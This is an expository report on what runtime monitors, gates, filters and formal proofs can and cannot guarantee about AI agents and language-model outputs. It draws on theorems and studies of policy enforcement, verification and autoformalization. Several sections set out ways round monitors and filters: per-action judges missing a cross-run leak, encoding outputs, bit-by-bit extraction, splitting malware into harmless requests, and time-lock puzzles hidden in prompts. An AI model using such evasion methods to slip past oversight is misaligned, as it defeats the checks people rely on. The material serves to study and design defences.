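That year Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do later or would have done with other inputs. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules for which every violation can be recognised at some finite point in the run.

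The run up to that point is called a bad prefix, and no continuation can repair it. In Schneider's example, a rule forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file. The sequence "read, compute, send" is a bad prefix, but "read, compute" isn't, because the program may never send anything. To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

Schneider contrasts this with a rule that every customer who pays must receive the service. The seller could always deliver later, so no finite run is a bad prefix. After the seller takes the money, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver.

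A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. If a rule forbids anyone from waiting more than 60 seconds for a resource, the monitor can detect a violation but can't stop time to prevent it. It could enforce a limit of 60 program steps by withholding the 61st.

### Ray's theorem for gates

Schneider's monitors end the whole run, whereas a gate usually blocks one tool call and lets the agent carry on. Tool calls also contain data such as names and amounts, and many can't be undone. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts the theory to this situation. The gate has a record of the actions that have taken effect, and it must decide on each new action before that action takes effect. It has to meet two requirements:

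- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect comply with the policy.
- Transparency: if everything the agent proposes complies with the policy, the gate changes nothing.

Either one is easy to meet alone. A gate that blocks everything is sound, and a gate that allows everything is transparent.

Ray models the gate as a register automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, a few registers that each store a value such as a name, and a counter for each key, for example one per supplier. According to the theorem, such a gate can meet both requirements for a policy that permits at least one run if and only if the policy is a safety property and a machine of this kind can recognise its bad prefixes.

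The "if" direction shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. The actions that take effect therefore never form a bad prefix, so the gate is sound. A compliant run has no bad prefix, so the gate never interferes with it.

For the "only if" direction, suppose that a gate meets both requirements for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden run *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, … has no bad prefix, which means that every finite initial part of it also begins a permitted run. When the agent proposes *x*₁, transparency requires the gate to allow it, because some permitted run begins with *x*₁. The same reasoning applies to *x*₂ and every later action, since at each step the gate has the same information as it would in a permitted run. The gate therefore allows the entire forbidden run, which contradicts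 soundness. The gate also shows that a simple machine can recognise the bad prefixes, since anyone can feed it a sequence of actions and note whether it blocks one.

(Ray's formal definition of soundness counts only bad prefixes as violations. Taken literally, a gate that allows everything would then "enforce" any rule that has no bad prefixes, so the proof needs the plainer definition above.)

Ray also shows that the limit is the same even if the gate makes random choices or replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one.

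The theorem holds only "relative to fixed oracle predicates". A predicate is a yes/no question about an action, and an oracle is a source that always answers it correctly. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that must never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. The gate receives the answer to "Does this text contain personal data?" as a single bit, and the theorem assumes that the bit is right. It guarantees only that the gate's decision follows correctly from the answers it receives. If a language model supplies the answers and some are wrong, the theorem no longer guarantees that the rule is followed, and Ray uses statistics for that case.

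Current agent monitors build on the same theory. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that turns each decision into a single solver query. This works because the record of a run is finite at any moment, and a safety property on a finite record becomes a formula that a solver can decide.

### Payments that must eventually be confirmed

Suppose the invoice company adds a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. This rule has no bad prefix, because a confirmation that hasn't arrived after a week could still arrive the next day. If the gate allows the payer's first payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never comes. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with a run in which the confirmation would have come.

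Some monitors have a third option, which is to hold actions back. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call such a monitor an edit automaton in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. It reports to the agent that the payment has gone through but keeps the payment in a queue. When the confirmation arrives, the monitor releases both the payment and the confirmation. If none arrives, no money leaves the account. Databases handle transactions similarly.

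If the owner confirms the payment, holding it in a queue until then works, but the company could instead require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce. If the bank confirms receipt, the confirmation will never arrive while the payment is in the queue. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their example, a monitor can't pretend to have sent an email if the program needs the reply.

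Holding back actions is even harder with agents, because an agent normally waits for the result of one tool call before choosing the next. Ligatti and Reddy point out that edit automata assume a program that doesn't depend on the results of its actions, and they call unlimited postponement "normally unrealistic".

An edit automaton that has to preserve the order of actions can also fail when payments overlap. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the payer always starts a new payment before the previous one is confirmed. The queue then always contains an unconfirmed payment, so the automaton would hold everything back forever, even though each confirmation does arrive.

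The practical solution is usually to replace the rule with a stricter safety property, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". A second payment before the first is confirmed creates a bad prefix, so a gate can block it. The company might still lose one payment, but not a series of them.

Another solution is to check the agent's plan in advance, as Soteria does, because a plan contains information about future steps that a monitor lacks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules such as "every incident ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed". Its software turns the plan into a finite diagram of states and searches it for a path on which a ticket stays open. The diagram simplifies loops, so the software can reject a safe plan. It can prove that a plan includes a step to request confirmation from a bank, but not that the bank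 will send it.

### Can software tell whether a policy forbids anything?

A typing error can make a rule useless. For example, a rule that blocks payments "above 10,000 and below 5,000 euros" never blocks anything. The company wants a program that finds such mistakes before it relies on the rules. Ray's other main result about rules concerns whether such a program can exist.

Ray proves that no program can always tell whether a policy ever forbids anything if the policy's language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to carry out any computation. For example, a policy can double the number in the first counter by repeatedly subtracting 1 from it and adding 2 to the second, which starts at zero, until the first reaches zero. For any computer program, somebody could therefore write a policy that carries out one step of the program each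 time the agent acts, and forbids something only if the program halts. Software that could analyse every such policy could also tell whether any given program ever halts, which is known to be impossible.

A company could end up with such a language from ordinary needs, such as a budget that goes down with each payment and up with each refund, a count of open invoices, and special rules for when either one reaches zero. A gate could still enforce these rules, since it only has to update two numbers at each step. But nobody can build a tool that analyses every policy of this kind in advance.

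The question becomes decidable if the counters can only rise and rules can compare each counter only with a fixed number. Rule A, the limit of 10,000 euros per supplier per day, fits this restriction. Three facts make it possible to analyse:

- Once a supplier's total exceeds 10,000, it can't fall again, so the software can treat all higher totals as one value. Counting in whole euros, this leaves 10,002 values: the numbers from 0 to 10,000, and "over".
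- Each supplier's total is independent of the others. If the rule can ever block a payment, it can do so in a run with a single supplier, and the software has to examine only one.
- A new day doesn't require resetting the counter. The rule uses a separate counter for each combination of supplier and date, provided that a trusted clock supplies the date.

The software can then search all the possibilities. It starts at 0, tries a payment of 6,000, then another, and reaches "over", which shows that the rule forbids something. In general, the search's memory use grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy, but its running time can grow exponentially.

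Rules in this restricted language can express spending caps, quotas, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. But they can't compare two counters, such as invoices received and invoices paid. That would bring back the original problem, because the difference between two rising numbers can go down as well as up.

Designers of rule languages therefore have to choose between rules that can express more and rules that software can always analyse. AgentSpec lets a programmer write any function as a condition, so no tool can analyse all of its policies. Cedar, by contrast, has no counters or loops, and software can translate its policies into formulas that solvers can always decide. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes analyses of Cedar policies that come with machine-checked proofs of correctness. The proofs don't cover the solver,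 which users have to trust. One analysis determines whether a policy denies every possible request. The analyses found likely mistakes in three of eight example applications, and the solver took less than 40 milliseconds per query. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses similar analysis on policies for agents' tools to find rules that permit everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.

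Cedar leaves the counting to the application, so analyzing the policy won't reveal a mistake in the company's code for adding up today's payments.

People can prove facts about particular policies even in a language that software can't always analyse. Sistla and colleagues did something similar when they had a model write proofs about Tether's 24 rules.

### Sorting the company's rules

The table applies these results to the company's three rules and the one about confirmations.

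| Rule | Bad prefix | Facts the gate needs | Exact enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: at most 10,000 euros per supplier per day | a payment that takes the total above 10,000 | past payments, the supplier's identity, the date | yes |
| B: no bank details to an unapproved address | a message that contains bank details and goes to such an address | which data are bank details | only for labelled data |
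| C: only genuine invoices | payment of a false invoice | what happened outside the company's records | no |
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | none | the future | no |

Rule A is essentially one of Ray's own examples, and it is exact as long as the company's records are right.

Rule B is exact if software copies the bank details from one labelled field to another, because the gate only has to check the label and look up the address. Once a model has read the details, the software has to label everything the model writes afterwards, which causes false blocks. Schneider explains that a monitor has to use a stricter rule of this kind because whether information has flowed from one place to another depends partly on what would have happened in other runs, and a monitor has access to only one.

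*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how a secret can leak without appearing in any message. In its example, a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders which times are free, but not why the others are taken. In one run, an ordinary meeting occupies a slot and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same times are free, but the meeting is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is harmless alone, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer that there is an interview. The policy requires the assistant to make the same offer in any two runs with the same free times. A single run can't violate this policy, so a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation.

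The researchers tested this with nine language models as judges. When the models judged each action separately, eight never blocked anything in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked an action in 3. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the difference every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. These results show that a monitor can miss an agent's leak, but they don't show that agents leak often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't leak the reason in any of 80 scheduling trials.

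The invoice company could have the same problem if the planner proposed different delivery days depending on a supplier's bank. The safest remedy is to have messages to outsiders written by a model that has never received the bank details. Pandey and colleagues note that this prevents the leak by design, but requires an extra model run and can make the messages less useful.

Rule C is a safety property, since paying a false invoice is a violation that no later step can undo. No program can compute from the company's records whether an invoice is genuine. If an oracle supplied that answer, a gate of a few lines could enforce the rule perfectly. The company can require a delivery note signed by the warehouse as well as a matching purchase order, and a gate can enforce that requirement exactly. If someone in the warehouse signs for paper that never came, the gate will still approve the payment.

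## Why can free text not be formally verified in general?

Suppose the planner adds a sentence to its payment order: "The invoice is genuine, and the owner would want it paid today." A gate can check the fields around this sentence, but the demand that every model output be formally verified covers the sentence too. The argument that nobody can meet this demand in general has four premises:

1. A proof needs a specification, and nobody has a complete one for "true", "harmless" or "what the user meant".
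2. A sentence often has several reasonable translations into logic.
3. A proof about the world is really a proof about a model of the world, and the model may be wrong.
4. Even with an exact specification, no program can decide for every text whether it complies.

Computer scientists have proved versions of the last premise, but only under important assumptions. The other three premises are observations that have exceptions.

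### Specifying "harmless"

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who want more formal verification, explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* why it is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed description of the world. A rule against advice that the model "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

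Designers can instead use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with the real target. The invoice company uses one when it treats an invoice as genuine if it matches an open purchase order. The proxy works until a fraudster learns to quote purchase order numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a capable AI system can cause the same problem by optimising for the proxy, so a specification may have to be very accurate to remain reliable.

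The premise applies only to complete specifications. A program can easily prove partial ones, such as that a message contains no digits or that every amount in it also appears in the purchase order. These properties concern the characters in the message, so proving them does not show that the message is true.

People also have good reasons to leave things unspecified. *Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (2026) argues that natural language suits open-ended situations because speakers can leave details out. An owner who writes "pay the usual suppliers" doesn't have to define "usual". The paper also proves, within its own mathematical framework, that beyond some level of precision, stating requirements takes more effort in natural language than in a formal one.

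### Several readings of one sentence

Ambiguity is a problem even in technical writing. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, discuss a sentence about a program that inserts an element into a list. It promises that if the index is "valid", the list will afterwards hold the new element there. The index is the element's position, counted from zero. A translator could write "valid" in two ways:

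0 ≤ *index* < *size*

0 ≤ *index* ≤ *size*

A list of three elements has positions 0, 1 and 2, so the first version is right for reading an element. When inserting an element, position 3 is also valid, because it adds the element to the end. A proof based on the first version would leave insertion at position 3 unchecked.

The researchers regard natural language as inherently ambiguous, so they don't ask for a single authoritative translation. When their tool has two plausible translations, it shows the programmer a case where they differ, and the programmer chooses the right result. This works well for a sentence that will govern a program for years. It is less practical for the planner's messages, because the owner would constantly have to answer questions such as whether "by Friday" means sent or received by Friday.

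### Guaranteed safe AI

The third premise is the main point of dispute over a research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. The programme combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas.

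In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), the developer of a widely used software-testing tool, objects that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort listing the threats and examining them directly. The talk's example is a proposal to require machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know nearly enough about the human body to write the world model this would need.

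A related objection is that a proof applies to a design, so somebody still has to check that the actual machine was built to that design and that nobody has tampered with it. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine, although hardware attestation can provide some evidence.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism and have several replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

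(1 − ε)^*n*

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The calculation is sound, but ε is an estimate that nobody can prove.

They also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so others can challenge them. This seems right, and it is a good reason to build world models, but a weaker reason to call the result a guarantee.

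The paper's boldest reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. But people also need to be able to check the model, and the paper acknowledges that it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand. It suggests having the verifier consider a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one.

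The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which requires far less knowledge of biology than proving a sequence harmless. They point out that engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Free text is much harder to verify because its effects depend on what readers do with it. To prove that the planner's sentence won't mislead anyone, the company would need a model of everyone who might read it.

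### Programs, codes and harmless pieces

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why a filter could not perfectly enforce even an exact specification of forbidden text.

The first reason is that text can contain a program. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort all programs into malware and harmless software. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and running time. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real computers have neither, but they note that detecting malware is also hard in practice.

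The second reason is that users can ask the model to encode its output. If a filter must block a text, it should also block an encrypted copy that the recipient can decrypt. Suppose the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can reverse. The filter must then block everything or nothing. For any forbidden text, some reversible code turns it into a permitted one, such as "Thank you for your order". The thank-you note might therefore be an encoded copy of the forbidden text, so the filter has to block it. The same argument applies to every other permitted text.

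This result holds even for texts of limited length, but it concerns filters that examine only the output. A filter that also reads the user's request may find the instructions for the code. The attack can also take many requests. In an extreme case described by Glukhov and colleagues, the filter permits only two replies, and a user extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time, using one reply for 0 and the other for 1. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 requests, which a limit on requests per account could stop.

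The third reason is that permitted pieces can add up to a forbidden whole. In one example, a user makes three requests in separate conversations:

- an email from a company that asks the reader to download an attachment
- a function that saves everything typed on a computer to a file
- a function that emails a file to a remote server

Each piece has legitimate uses, but together they make a program that steals passwords and the email to spread it. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can detect this. However, the attacker must know which pieces to request and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a security problem and rely more on controlling access and monitoring users.

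### Hiding a request from a faster filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a different limit, which arises because a filter that checks prompts usually does far less computation than the model it protects. An attacker can exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, a message encrypted so that anyone can decrypt it after a fixed amount of computation.

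The puzzle is based on repeated squaring. For example, we can start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 77 after each step. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the squarings. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, the number is so large that nobody else can find its factors, so everyone else has to do all the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help.

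The attack then works like this:

1. The attacker picks the two factors and uses the shortcut to lock a harmful request quickly.
2. A text generator normally makes random choices between possible next words. The attacker uses the locked request in place of the random numbers, so the resulting prompt reads like any other.
3. The model works out which choices produced the prompt, does all the squarings, opens the request and follows it.
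4. The filter doesn't have time for the squarings, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter is much faster than the model. It also requires a model built to find and solve hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. An ordinary model would need instructions to do this, and a filter could search for those instructions. The theorem therefore shows that some models can't be protected by a fast prompt filter, but not that the payer's model is one of them.

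Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for outputs that holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. For this proof they construct both the model and the standard of harm, so that an output counts as harmful because of a puzzle hidden in it. They compare their constructions to weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial until someone exploited them, such as one that thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

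### Worst cases and ordinary use

These theorems all show that no check can be right in every case, but they don't give an error rate for ordinary messages. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind and measures how often the problem occurs.

In this setting, an assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. One program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that if each approval needs evidence that a machine can check, no finite set of rules can approve every safe program without approving any unsafe ones. If the programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide exactly which are safe, but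 in the worst case it has to run a program for nearly the whole limit.

The measurements used 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. However, every gatekeeper designed to save time failed on all eight programs written to defeat it, and only the gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time limit got them all right. Random programs are not much like the code that agents write, so the percentages don't carry over to agent code, but the contrast between random and hostile programs probably does.

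A gatekeeper can also avoid dangerous mistakes by refusing whenever it is unsure. For example, it can approve only programs that don't contain the forbidden instruction. This blocks some safe programs but never approves an unsafe one. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a related limit, that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case, however complex. It recommends verifying individual cases instead of describing all acceptable behaviour in advance.

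The theorems therefore matter most when someone is trying to defeat the check. The reader agent opens emails from strangers, some of whom may be trying to do this, so a low error rate on ordinary mail is not very reassuring.

### Proofs about a model's weights

A company that wants a "verified" model could ask for a proof about the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), about a single output, or about the software around the model.

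A proof about the weights would cover every input in some stated set. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* why nobody can try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 texts of 20 tokens, so a practical verifier has to use the structure of the network or of the inputs. Their method approximates a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a simpler machine, but it covers only transformers with one layer.

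Using a network's structure to verify it is also hard. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that verification is NP-complete even for a common, simple type of network. In practice, methods that always reach an answer can take exponentially long. The property researchers study most is also modest. It requires only that small changes to a particular image do not change the label the network gives it.

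Hatfield-Dodds argued in 2024 that even a model with a few billion weights was far too large for verification tools. The talk added that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. Researchers made progress on both points in 2026, though on much simpler networks:

- Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated limits on the outputs of a network with over a billion weights by splitting the work between two processors. The network had a single hidden layer, and the test measured memory use, not whether the limits were tight enough to prove anything useful.
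- Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, improved proofs for small transformers that recognise handwritten digits. When the network only had to tell 0 from 1, the share of images with a proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same amount of change to the images, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%.
- Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, proved 12 of 15 small networks exactly right in the rounded arithmetic that computers actually use. The largest has about 195,000 weights.

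The networks in the last study are unusual because a language model wrote their weights directly from a specification, without training. One checks the 16-digit numbers on payment cards, and the proof covers all 10^16 possible numbers. The proof took a tenth of a second because the network can be in only 145 internal states as it works through the digits. Another network finds shortest paths. It is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and outputs 4,096 for anything longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule.

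Larger proofs of this kind would not show whether the planner's sentence is true, because even a verifier that could handle any network would need a specification of truth to check it against.

### Proofs about outputs and the surrounding software

For the outputs to a single prompt, statistics can give a limit on the risk. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe a standard method. If *n* independent answers to the same prompt include no harmful one, then with 99% confidence the chance of a harmful answer is at most

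1 − 0.005^(1/*n*)

For 1,000 answers this is about 0.5%. The researchers' own method searches for harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities the model assigns to them. The sum can't exceed the true risk, so it can prove that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe. Both methods rely on a classifier or a person to label answers as harmful, and neither can correct a wrong label.

The invoice company benefits most from proofs about the software surrounding the model. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes proofs that cover the actions an agent can take through a verified boundary, whatever the model writes. The function that never returns more than 500 euros is a small example. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the boundary, and it doesn't cover truthfulness or deception, because the boundary doesn't interpret the model's text.

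### Outputs that are already formal

Some outputs of language models, mainly code, mathematical proofs and structured plans, can be formally verified because they are already in a formal language. If the specification is formal too, a program can check the output against it without interpreting any sentences.

The proof checker Lean verified every step of the 2026 proofs about Tether's labels, so nobody has to trust the language model that helped write them. But somebody must still confirm that the theorem is the one intended. Suppose a company asks for a proof that large payments always need approval, and the model writes a theorem about every payment "above 10,000 and below 5,000 euros". Lean would accept a proof, because no such payment exists and the theorem is trivially true. A definition could also be wrong in a subtler way, for example if "payment" left out refunds. Lean would catch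 neither mistake, because it only checks the proof against the stated theorem. Reading a one-line theorem and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires somebody who understands the formal language.

Code can be verified in the same way. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a programmer or model can write a particular program simply enough that it can be proved correct. Sometimes a specification already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from one programming language to another, where the old program defines what the new one must do. Plans can also be verified, such as the flowcharts of tool calls that Soteria checks before an agent starts.

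This suggests moving as much as possible out of free text and into code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes research on extracting what a model has learned and turning it into verified programs, but expects this to work for only part of a model's knowledge. It compares the model to a physicist, who could program a method for steering a rocket but not how they recognise their own mother. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but expects that machine learning will remain better at some tasks and that the risks of those tasks will need other safeguards.

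The invoice company can do this with half of the planner's sentence. It can ignore the claim that "the invoice is genuine" and rely on the purchase order and delivery note that its gate checks. The only way it can check that "the owner would want it paid today" is to ask the owner.

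## How reliable is translating text into logic and checking the result?

Some sentences that agents write have a specification, but only in prose. Suppose a supplier asks when a company will pay, and an agent answers, "Your invoice is for 3,000 euros, so we will pay it within 14 days." The company has written payment terms. If somebody translated both the terms and the answer into logic, a solver could determine whether the answer follows from the terms.

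In autoformalization, a model translates natural language into a formal language. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct translations of a sentence can differ even in the concepts they name. For "Every student passed some exam", one translation could treat passing as a relation between a student and an exam, a second could use a single property, "passed some exam", and a third could bring in grades and define passing as getting a sufficient one. All three are defensible, but the second can't express which exam somebody passed, and only the third can express grades.

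A solver also does not use the meanings of the names in a formula. If `Paid` were replaced with `Rejected` throughout, every proof would still be valid. A translation therefore needs a vocabulary that defines each name in plain words.

### From a policy document to a verdict

Amazon sells this kind of checking as a service called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe its two stages. The first stage translates the policy document, and a company needs to do it only once per document:

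1. Software splits the document into passages.
2. A model turns each passage into variables and rules. Each variable has a type, such as number or yes/no, and a description in English. If a rule contains a syntax error, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. Software merges variables with similar descriptions and combines all the rules into one set, *M*.
4. People who know the subject can inspect, test and correct the rules. This step is optional.

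The second stage runs for every answer that the company wants to check:

1. Three models separately translate the question and answer into premises *P*, the facts that the text takes as given, and a conclusion *C*.
2. A solver compares the three translations. The confidence score is the share of them that imply "if *P*, then *C*". By default, all three must do so.
3. The solver tests *P* and *C* against the rules and returns a verdict.

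The table shows the main verdicts for a company with two rules. The company pays invoices below 5,000 euros within 14 days, and every invoice amount is positive. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies".

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C* | "Your invoice is for 3,000 euros, so we will pay it within 14 days." |
| Invalid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | "Your invoice is for 3,000 euros, so you will wait longer than 14 days." |
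| Satisfiable | neither *C* nor ¬*C* follows | "We will pay your invoice within 14 days." |
| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* | "Your invoice is for −200 euros, so we will pay it within 14 days." |
| Translation ambiguous | the translations disagree | One model counts the 14 days from the invoice date, another from delivery. |

The solver has to test for "impossible" first, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion and the answer about −200 euros would otherwise count as valid. The service also returns separate results for text that is too complex and for text that its vocabulary can't express.

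### A ticket for the park

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park's admission policy. A ticket normally costs $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but the park adds a $10 processing fee to any discounted ticket. Visitors can pay up to half of admission with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 each and are sold in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

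A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says no. The obvious calculation supports this answer, but a visitor who buys 15 credits can get in:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Spent before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
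| Spent with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

This visitor can use at most 15 credits, since 20 would cover more than half of the $38.125. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer valid. The service returned "satisfiable" and two scenarios, one with credits and one without.

Most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong, because the visitor is free to buy credits. The translation treats the number of credits as a fact missing from the question, not as the visitor's choice, so the solver finds that "no" could be true. Its verdict is correct for a formula that doesn't quite match the visitor's question.

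### What 99.4% soundness means

In the main test, An and colleagues used 563 question-answer pairs based on 59 documents. Of the answers, 377 were correct. The researchers made most of the 186 incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or negating the claim. They ran the test three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, and nobody corrected the automatically translated rules beforehand.

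| | Service returns "valid" | Service returns anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Faulty answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

The headline result is a soundness of 99.4%. In logic, a sound system never proves anything false. Here the word has a weaker meaning:

soundness = 1 − false approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%

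The denominator includes the 1,510 decisions in which the service approved nothing. A check that rejected every answer would therefore score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approved, which was 14.9%.

Someone who receives a "valid" verdict needs to know how often such verdicts are wrong. Of the 179 approvals, 10 were wrong (5.6%, or about 1 in 18). If half of the answers had been faulty instead of a third, about 1 approval in 9 would have been wrong at the same error rates.

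Used as a gate, the service approved 10 of 558 faulty answers (1.8%) and blocked 962 of 1,131 correct ones (85.1%). The mistakes presumably come from the translations, since the solver's part is exact. Requiring three translations to agree, rather than using a single one, reduced the number of faulty answers approved from 27 to 10, but also reduced the number of correct answers approved from 317 to 169.

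The researchers compared the service with judge models, which read the document and the answer and decide directly. They also tested several systems from other groups, including LINC, which translates text into logic for a theorem prover, and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies among several of a model's answers. The table shows a selection.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
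|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 6.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Automated Reasoning checks | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Three judge votes, all agreeing | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86.3% | 21.1% | 10.8% |

The case for logic is weaker here than the headline suggests. An approval from the thinking judge was nearly as reliable as one from Amazon's service, and the judge approved almost four times as many correct answers, but it also approved about five times as many faulty ones. Amazon's service makes sense for a company that must avoid wrong approvals and has another way to handle the answers the service doesn't approve, which made up 89% of this test. LINC's approvals were the most reliable, but it failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 items.

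### Correcting the rules and revising the answers

Human vetting improves these results. An and colleagues tested the service on 62 statements about Ryanair's refund policy, before and after people had corrected the rules. After the corrections, the service approved 45.5% of the correct statements (20 of 44), up from 25% (11 of 44), and false approvals fell from two to none. The test contained only 18 faulty statements, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. People had also used some of the statements while correcting the rules, and only about a third were new.

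One correction concerned denied boarding, when an airline refuses to let a passenger on board. The document first states that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel, but later lists exceptions, including denied boarding. The model had translated both passages as absolute rules, so a question about denied boarding led to the verdict "impossible". The service listed the two conflicting rules, which showed people what to fix.

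Other problems were in the document itself. It offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who waited and then flew. No translator can resolve that, so somebody at the airline has to decide. The whole job took several hours.

A model can also use the service's feedback to revise its answers. With vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers, for which the feedback shows which missing condition determines whether the answer holds. In the payment example, the agent would add the invoice amount to its answer.

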